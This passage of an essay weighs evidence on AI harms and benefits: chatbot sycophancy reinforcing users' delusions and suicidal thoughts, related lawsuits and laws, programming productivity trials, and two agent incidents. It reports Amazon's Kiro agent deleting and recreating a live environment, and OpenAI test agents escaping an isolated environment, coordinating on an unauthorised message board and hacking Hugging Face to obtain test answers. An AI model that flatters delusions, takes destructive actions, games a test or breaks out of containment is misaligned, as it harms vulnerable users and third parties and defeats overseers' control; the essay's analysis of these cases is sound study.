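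Watters takes her main argument from the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers are not neutral servants of progress, because they depend on companies and the military for the chance to do their work. In one of his examples, machine tools, engineers could have recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, which would have left machinists with much of the control. Manufacturers and the US Air Force instead backed tools that office staff could program, a choice that was partly about who would be in charge. Watters concludes that people can make choices about AI too, including refusing it.

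This is a fair criticism of anyone who tells schools that AI is inevitable. It is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that institutions can and should intervene at many points. A school also cannot learn from an account of who holds power how a particular tutor affects the children who use it. Watters says flatly that AI does not work as advertised, but the Turkish students learned no less with the hint-giving version, and the Middlebury students seem to have learned more with an ordinary chatbot. A school may have good reasons to refuse both, but it should consider the benefits its students may miss.

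Watters has a stronger case about who decides how the product behaves. Liu and colleagues note that companies build chatbots to give immediate, complete answers, whereas a good mentor sometimes holds back. A company could give students hints by default, but it might lose those who just want their homework done.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none on deskilling. They attribute this partly to the industry's influence over academic research. Education researchers and economists have run dozens of trials on these effects, but the people who build the models appear to be paying little attention to them.

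Other critics, including Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, and the education scholar sava saheli singh, object to calling careful use of AI "harm reduction". The term comes from public health, where it covers measures such as giving clean needles to people who inject drugs. A school that buys chatbots for all its students is supplying the product itself, including to children who never asked for it, whereas a needle clinic supplies no drugs and serves only people who already inject. If ordinary use of chatbots turns out to be harmful, lessons in careful use may reduce the harm to each child, but the school's purchase will have exposed more children to it.

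The comparison works better for students who already use ChatGPT at home. A teacher can show them how to ask it for a hint, or use a supervised test to show them how much they have learned, and the school does not have to buy anything. If teachers refused to discuss AI in class, these students would have to work out how to use ChatGPT alone, and it gives them the whole answer unless they ask it not to.

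## Chatbots and users with delusions or suicidal thoughts

The trials on writing and studying mostly tested healthy people for minutes or weeks. The worst harm people attribute to chatbots has happened outside trials, to users who confided in one for weeks or months and became delusional or killed themselves. Companies, courts and legislators have responded more to these cases than to any other suspected injury from ordinary chatbot use, so these cases are also a test of how well risk management works.

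### How a chatbot can strengthen a false belief

Suppose a woman who has slept badly for a week sees a grey car outside her house on two mornings. A friend may tell her that the street is full of grey cars and change the subject. But if she asks an agreeable chatbot whether someone is watching her, it may call her worry understandable and suggest that she write down the number plate, and the next day she may come back with that number and two more.

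Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. This encourages sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model also bases each reply on the conversation so far. After a hundred messages about a user's belief that they are being watched, most of the text treats the surveillance as real, so a reply that continues the story fits better than one that questions it. The model may also invent supporting details, and it is available at night, when the user's friends are asleep.

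Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that these features do harm in combination with a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, describes a similar idea called the "amplification spiral", in which the chatbot helps to build the delusion as well as failing to correct it. Both are hypotheses about what happens to patients, but researchers can test the chatbot's part without involving them. Clegg (2025), in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, describes a test that used 16 simulated conversations with a user who was becoming delusional. Every model sometimes failed to challenge the delusion. Anthropic's Claude 4 did best and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. Both are now old models, but the gap between them suggests that developers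 can reduce the problem.

Clinicians hesitate to use the term "AI psychosis" because it implies that AI causes a distinct illness, which nobody has shown. Psychosis can include hallucinations and disordered thinking, whereas many of the users in reported cases seem to have had only delusions. Doctorow regards the term as a useful analogy. Glyph expects that most of AI's effects on the mind will not be psychosis and will have no close match in the medical literature. If so, the term could lead doctors to look for the wrong thing.

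### Individual cases and lawsuits

Doctors' reports of single patients show how hard it is to tell how much a chatbot contributed to a patient's symptoms. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl in London who arrived at hospital hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages on her phone in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also had a cold and gone without sleep for a week, and she had a mild fever and a racing heart, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness too. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) concludes that the chatbot reinforced the patient's delusions but was not the main cause.

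Some cases ended in death. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from confiding in them. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help and that he had evaded its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use. That August Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. He had believed that she was spying on him, and ChatGPT had apparently told him that his fears were justified.

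Frances and Pierre (2026) report at least ten such lawsuits by the end of 2025 against OpenAI and Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. The lawsuits concerned six adults and four minors, and seven of these ten people had died by suicide. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the lawyers' motion involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

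More families have sued since, including a Canadian mother in June (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases, including one over the death of Mathias Habib at 15. According to the complaint, he had no history of mental illness, and ChatGPT persuaded him over three months that life was suffering. If that is accurate, chatbots can also endanger people who were not already ill.

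The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common such harm is, because a family can sue only if it knows about the conversations and finds a lawyer. The conversations are unusually good evidence because they record what the chatbot wrote and when, but they cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### OpenAI's percentages

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Another 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* could turn the first percentage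 into a number of people:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

The same calculation gives 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. A bad reply could do serious harm to any of these people, but the figures do not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have it even if chatbots did not exist.

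Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require knowing how many of the same 800 million people would have shown signs of psychosis or mania that week without it. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 would mean that ChatGPT added 60,000 cases if that number were 500,000, but prevented 40,000 if it were 600,000.

The figure of 560,000 is uncertain because OpenAI's detection system makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 5,000, 160,000 of the people counted would be healthy. The system must also miss people who are ill but don't show it in what they type.

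### Clinical records

Psychiatric records come closer to showing harm, because a clinician has met the patient. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee since December 2022. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. The share among patients with psychosis must be higher, but the researchers do not report how many patients had psychosis.

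In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot appeared to amplify symptoms the patient already had. It appeared to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen patients were in their first psychotic episode, which suggests people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Most patients had needed psychiatric help before, though, and 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication.

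According to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*, a Danish team searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbots seemed to have harmed 38 of them. That is a similar rate, about 0.07%, but the Danish figure also includes suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, told NR Times in *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that these cases were "the tip of the iceberg", since the study could count only cases where staff had learned of the chatbot use and written it down. He also thought that part of the recent increase came from staff paying more attention to chatbot use.

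Such attention can inflate the count, because a doctor who has read about AI psychosis may blame a chatbot for a relapse that would have happened anyway. Neither team compared its patients with similar patients who did not use chatbots.

Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% is the share of patients whose clinicians recorded apparent harm from chatbots over more than three years. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who showed signs of illness in a single week, whatever the cause. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two measure different things.

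### Trials of loneliness and attachment

Randomised trials can establish cause, but they are far too small to study psychosis. At OpenAI's rate, a trial with 2,000 people would include one or two who showed signs of it in a given week. Researchers have instead measured milder, more common effects.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the inner workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged friendship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the difference shrank to four points by the twentieth conversation. Yet they became more attached to the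 warm versions, and were about six points sadder when a week's conversations ended. After four weeks, the conversations had not detectably benefited people's mental or social health.

Harm from radium or lead rises with the dose, but attachment in this trial did not keep rising with the model's warmth. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, and very warm ones put people off. A company that tuned its chatbot to be as likeable as possible could therefore unintentionally bring it close to the most habit-forming level.

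In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others, as a control group, for one day. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in that group also met others more often, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. Their mood and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

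The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. All the participants had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week and knew how long they would have to go without it, so their expectations may explain some of the effect.

Other trials are more reassuring. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks, and the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used a wellbeing app became less lonely over a semester than those who did not. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links long-term companionship with chatbots to lower wellbeing, but it did not assign people at random, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek it.

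### Old delusions or a new range of injuries

Doctorow thinks AI psychosis is a new form of an older problem. In his March essay in Pluralistic, he compares it to Morgellons, a belief that wires are growing in one's body, and to gang-stalking delusion, a belief that a hidden group is sending threats through song lyrics and street signs. Both have precedents going back centuries. The internet made them worse by helping sufferers find and encourage one another, and a chatbot can encourage them without their having to find anyone. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* supports part of this, noting that people with psychosis have worked the latest technology into their delusions for more than a century. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot can reply to the person using it.

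On this view, milder harm should be a weaker form of the severe harm. Doctorow suggests that someone who habitually asks a chatbot to explain things might ask about a coincidence and be led into a false belief that would otherwise have faded within minutes. He would expect this mainly in people prone to such beliefs, and much less in programmers who use AI as a plugin.

Glyph's factory metaphor implies a wider range of injuries. Factory injuries differ in kind as well as severity, and AI users could likewise lose sleep, time or judgement without becoming at all delusional. On this view, most of those harmed would have no psychiatric history. One commenter in his thread suggested repetitive strain injury as a better metaphor because it builds up through ordinary use. Glyph concedes in a later reply that he knows at least two people who use LLMs all the time and seem unaffected, and that he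 has no idea what they do differently.

The Vanderbilt records fit Doctorow's account better, because the chatbot mostly seemed to amplify existing symptoms. But psychiatric records cannot test Glyph's prediction, since people who are only slightly harmed do not go to psychiatric clinics. The trial by Zhao and colleagues is a better test, and it found a slight harm in ordinary users, which few of them could have noticed without a comparison group. However, this was probably because AI had replaced some conversations with other people, which is less sinister than the "brain poison" Glyph fears. The harm was also no greater in people who used AI for more hours a day, though it was greater in those who had been using ChatGPT for longer.

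The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people both as harms and as possible early stages of a crisis. If they are early stages, someone could intervene before a delusion takes hold.

### What the safeguards have achieved

People in the middle of a delusion are unlikely to follow advice about careful use, so the companies have to provide most of the protection. By October 2025 OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It had also made crisis hotlines easier to reach, begun to switch sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take a break. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model most associated with sycophancy,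 from ChatGPT.

OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80% less common in conversations about mental health. In deliberately difficult test conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, the new model met the standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers, although they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

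The chatbot's responses improved substantially, which suggests that the August model had been much less safe than it could have been. The improvements do not show that fewer users became delusional or killed themselves, and OpenAI wrote the standards and did most of the measuring itself. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations that provide some outside support. In these, GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, and a newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusions.

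### New laws and old liability rules

California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. People injured by a breach of the law can sue.

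California's law requires chatbots to remind users to take a break every three hours during continuous use, but only if the operator knows the users are minors. This would not help a teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night, or an adult like Soelberg. Substrate's *On 'AI psychosis'* quotes a broader description of the law, as requiring chatbots to remind heavy users to take breaks.

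New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and reminders to users of all ages that they are not talking to a person. Illinois has banned the use of AI to provide therapy. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, a rule that was scheduled to take effect in August 2026. Such notices may help someone who is confused about what a chatbot is, but a person can know that it is a machine and still believe what it writes.

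The lawsuits could have a larger effect by making companies pay for injuries. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) identifies two obstacles. Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies to products, but courts have usually treated software as a service. Families who allege negligence or wrongful death must also prove that the chatbot caused the harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to go ahead in a case about a 14-year-old's suicide. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

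OpenAI failed to halt a suit by Soelberg's estate, which is separate from the one brought by his mother's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Tech Justice Law expected its October cases to join the coordinated proceedings in San Francisco.

### A faster response, with most of the data still private

Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Users and especially their relatives have been writing to him since then, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Legislators acted on such concerns much sooner than they did for earlier products. The table gives the time from an early warning to the first general rule or limit aimed at the harm.

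| Harm | Early warning | Rule or limit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust in British factories | 1898 | 1931 | 33 |
| Lead from petrol in the United States | 1922 | 1973 | 51 |
| Radium in American dial factories | 1924 | 1941 | 17 |
| Companion chatbots in New York | 2023 | 2025 | 2 |

The comparison is rough, and a formal rule may not work in practice. Dial factories had also largely stopped lip-pointing within two years of the 1924 warning, long before there was a formal limit. But the speed of the response to chatbots supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that institutions can react to surprises. It also fits the history of air crashes, since these deaths too were sudden and shocking, and families could often read what the chatbot had written. A slight rise in loneliness across millions of users would not provoke the same response.

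OpenAI can examine far more of these conversations than anyone else. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, told Clegg that AI companies repeatedly make claims about safety without letting outside researchers test them. The day after OpenAI published its estimates, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, made a similar complaint in a New York Times article, which Raicu discusses in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. From July 2027 California will require operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but these counts will not show what happened to the users afterwards. Lawyers can demand internal documents in court, which is how the public learned about PFAS in West Virginia's water.

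Companies have a good reason not to hand over millions of intimate conversations, since most of the people who wrote them never agreed to it. But researchers do not need all of them. ChatGPT users can download their own chat history, so a psychiatric clinic could collect it from consenting patients and compare the dates of their chats with their medical records, without needing OpenAI's permission.

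## Programming assistants and autonomous agents: real benefits and a new kind of hazard

In Glyph's thread, jackeric objected that lead and asbestos at least did their jobs, while language models do not. Programming is a good test of this objection because researchers can measure how long programmers take to produce working software. If jackeric is right, programmers should give up AI because it wastes their time, whether or not it also harms them. If AI does help them, it resembles asbestos more closely than jackeric thought.

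### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

The best early evidence favoured jackeric. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 programmers in the trial worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and had contributed to them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks in advance, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

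The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%.

The programmers recorded the measured times themselves, task by task, so their own notes contradicted their overall impression. This supports Glyph's advice to keep a log, but not his harsher rule that LLM users' reports should not be trusted at all, since a log is also a user's report.

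The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. Those in the trial knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict standards, and more than half had never used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. The trial was also small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that if repeated trials varied as much as those in medicine and economics, their results could range from AI cutting the time taken by 55% to nearly tripling it. One trial is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers in general. The gap between the effect these programmers perceived and the times they recorded is harder to dismiss, because the same people supplied both figures.

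### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new ones took 4% less. Either difference could have been due to chance. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly reports that the original group's result hardly changed, when it had gone from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up.

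METR considers its new figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

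The missing tasks were probably those on which AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true saving was larger than measured. That is likely, but the programmers' reluctance does not prove it, because people dislike giving up a tool whether it helps them or they have merely got used to it. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

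METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. The pilot shows that better models help people more, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

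### More code, but little more finished work

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who began using coding agents in January 2026. Over nearly four months, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents, according to a forecast based on colleagues who did not use them. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to check, and merging it adds the changes to the product. The increase did not clearly fade, so it was probably not due only to novelty.

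The engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who did may have had more work that suited them. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns one of the two tools they studied. They point out that a merged pull request is not necessarily valuable. They also found that engineers were much more likely to try an agent if people around them already used one. Engineers may be copying one another, so an agent's popularity within a company is weak evidence that it works.

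Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to find out what happened to the extra code. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks and projects they finished did not detectably rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks had not become larger either. The delay was in checking, where reviewers took longer, made more comments and sent a larger share of the code back for changes. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment.

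These firms resemble the early factories that bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts. Producing work faster gains them little if the same few people still have to check all of it. Firms could reorganise the checking, so the result reflects how they used agents up to March 2026, not a permanent limit on the gains.

Glyph explains in *What Is Code Review For?* why more reviewing is a poor remedy. People cannot concentrate well enough to check more than about 400 lines at a time, and they miss faults they are not looking for. A human colleague also learns from a reviewer's comments, but he thinks an LLM largely doesn't. Glyph would rather avoid LLM-written code altogether, but advises people who use it to rely on automated tests that reject faulty code every time.

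Programmers' own estimates are much higher than the gains in these records. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, typical answers were 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on that chart.

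Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR was able to check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents may also be unusually keen on AI, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

### The futzing fraction

Glyph has proposed a way for people to check whether an LLM saves them time, in a blog post called *The Futzing Fraction*. (To futz is to fiddle about without achieving much.) The fraction compares the time a task takes with an LLM, including failed attempts, with the time it would take by hand:

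Futzing fraction = (W + I + C) ÷ (P × H)

W is the time a person spends writing the request, I is the time the model takes to answer, and C is the time the person spends checking the answer. P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is how long the task takes by hand. Dividing by P accounts for failed attempts, because a person whose attempts succeed half the time needs two attempts on average. The LLM saves time only if the fraction is below 1.

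Suppose a task would take a programmer 40 minutes by hand. With an AI assistant, each attempt takes 15 minutes, of which the programmer spends four writing the request, three waiting and eight checking the result.

| Attempts that succeed | Average time with the LLM | Futzing fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 minutes | 0.5 |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 0.75 |
| 25% | 60 minutes | 1.5 |

In the last row, the programmer loses 20 minutes per task on average. But the assistant's code works at the first attempt on one task in four, saving 25 minutes each time, and those may be the tasks the programmer remembers. Glyph compares stories about such successes to a photograph of a slot machine paying a jackpot, which does not show that players win on average.

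The programmer could get a lower fraction by skipping the checks, but would have to deal with the errors later. The waiting time doesn't count for someone who does other useful work while the model runs. The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but a person may learn from a failure or be asking for something the model cannot do.

H is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. In a small version of METR's trial, a programmer could toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then compare the average times. METR still had a wide margin of error after 246 tasks, so one person's 40 tasks would reveal only a large difference. But a threefold gain in speed, such as METR's typical respondent claimed, ought to be detectable.

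### Two very large rewrites

Some projects completed in 2026 suggest that AI does more than make programmers feel productive. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving it to Rust from another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the work in 11 days.

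GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where many programmers store their code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, who did most of the work with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

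Both companies stand to gain from such stories, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. The estimate of a year or two is also the kind of guess that METR's programmers got wrong, but their error of about 40 percentage points is too small to account for the saving here. Even if a team could have finished in six months, GitHub's engineer would have needed far less labour.

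At Glyph's limit of 400 lines per sitting, reading a program as long as Bun would take more than 1,300 sittings, or about 120 a day for 11 days. One engineer could not have checked the new version that way, so confidence in it has to come mainly from automated tests, as Glyph recommends. Unlike a rewrite, most programming has no old version to test against, and other work has even fewer automatic checks. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

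Jackeric's objection no longer holds for programming. AI now saves skilled people a great deal of time on many tasks, although most of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data were not finishing much more software as a result. Doctorow's skilled programmers were right that the tool is useful, but Glyph was right that they are poor judges of how useful it is. His own sense of how many hours he has wasted is open to the same doubt, unless he has logged them. None of these studies tests whether experienced programmers are losing skill, and beginners could go on learning less even while their output rises.

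### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Faster work is worth less if it causes more failures. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The more serious one happened in December 2025, after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a service that customers use to track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours in part of China.

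Amazon replied on its website that the cause was "user error", not AI. An engineer had broader access rights than intended, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It denied that the second incident had affected its cloud business. It also said it had added safeguards, including a requirement that a second person approve access to live systems.

The dispute resumed in March, after Amazon's shopping site failed for several hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the features of recent incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal document. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

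Even if Amazon's account of the December outage is accurate, the agent was still part of the cause. Excessive access made the outage possible, but the agent chose the drastic action, which an experienced engineer with the same access might well have avoided. Calling this user error is a little like blaming the worker in Glyph's factory for not washing the cut. Still, Amazon did more than tell its engineers to be careful. It required a second person's approval, which would also stop a careless human.

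These reports cannot show whether AI makes outages more common, because Amazon had outages before it had coding agents and journalists are more likely to write about one that involves AI. A useful comparison would need the number of failures per thousand changes, with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty. Amazon could calculate this but has not published it. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros, which sells software for monitoring programmers. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. This is a warning sign, but the data show a trend as AI spread and do not compare similar changes made with and without it.

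### Agents that broke into another company

Kiro had permission to act on the system it damaged. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had entered part of the company's internal network and reached some internal data and login credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and data it offers to the public, and it did not yet know whose agents had broken in.

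Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse for the test. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the open internet. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI attributes all of this to the narrow goal of passing the test. That goal was enough to lead to the break-in without any hostility towards Hugging Face or any wider plan.

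The scale became clear in August, when OpenAI published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

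It is unclear how soon OpenAI noticed the activity. The company says its security team discovered it internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face had contained the attack. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's team found the activity late, but an early discovery would be much more reassuring about the company's monitoring.

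A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows how quickly such abilities are growing. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reports that two OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had designed the network to be secure and planted no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, had never succeeded. The typical cost for the newer successful model was $168.

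The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore does not mean that anyone with $168 can break into a real company. But in April the institute had only just seen a model defeat its small, weakly defended network, so the improvement took eight months.

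### Why this differs from electricity and radium

An autonomous agent can respond to the measures people take against it, unlike electricity or radium. When a barrier blocks an agent, the agent can use the result to choose a different approach. To do this it needs a goal and the ability to act on what it finds, but not consciousness or wishes. A lead screen that stops radiation today will stop the same radiation tomorrow, so engineers could measure the hazard, build a barrier with some margin and trust it until it wore out.

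A good safety record is therefore weaker evidence for agents than for wiring. A fuse that has worked in a million houses will almost certainly work in the next one, but a new model may find a flaw in a test environment that has contained a thousand earlier agents. Agents can also share what they find, as OpenAI's did, so one discovery can defeat the same barrier in many places at once. The usual comparisons with earlier technologies, whether reassuring or alarming, omit this difference.

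In another respect, agents are easier to deal with than radium. The break-in came to light within days, and Hugging Face reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events, whereas the evidence in the dial painters' bones went unexamined for years. Investigators can learn from such records as they do from air crashes, provided that people can survive the first serious failure.

### Does ordinary security still work?

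Narayanan and Kapoor's account has a good answer to the claim that an adaptive hazard is new. Computer security has always had to plan for human opponents, who choose how to attack. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend established methods for controlling AI too, such as giving each program access only to what it needs, monitoring what it does and shutting it down automatically if it misbehaves. They also expect AI to help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and they rely on resilience to limit the damage from attacks that still succeed.

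Much of what happened at Hugging Face supports the view that AI is a normal technology. The company's own monitoring, which uses an LLM to sort real threats from false alarms, detected the intrusion. Its staff closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, which are standard measures after any break-in. AI agents analysed the records in hours, work that would usually have taken people days. OpenAI imposed stricter controls on its test systems and accepted that they would slow its research.

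The incident also supports Narayanan's doubts about restricting who may use powerful models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards. A restriction that stops the defender but not the attacker is worse than no restriction. Hugging Face does not conclude that safeguards are wrong, however, and a company could reasonably give trusted defenders special access, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face.

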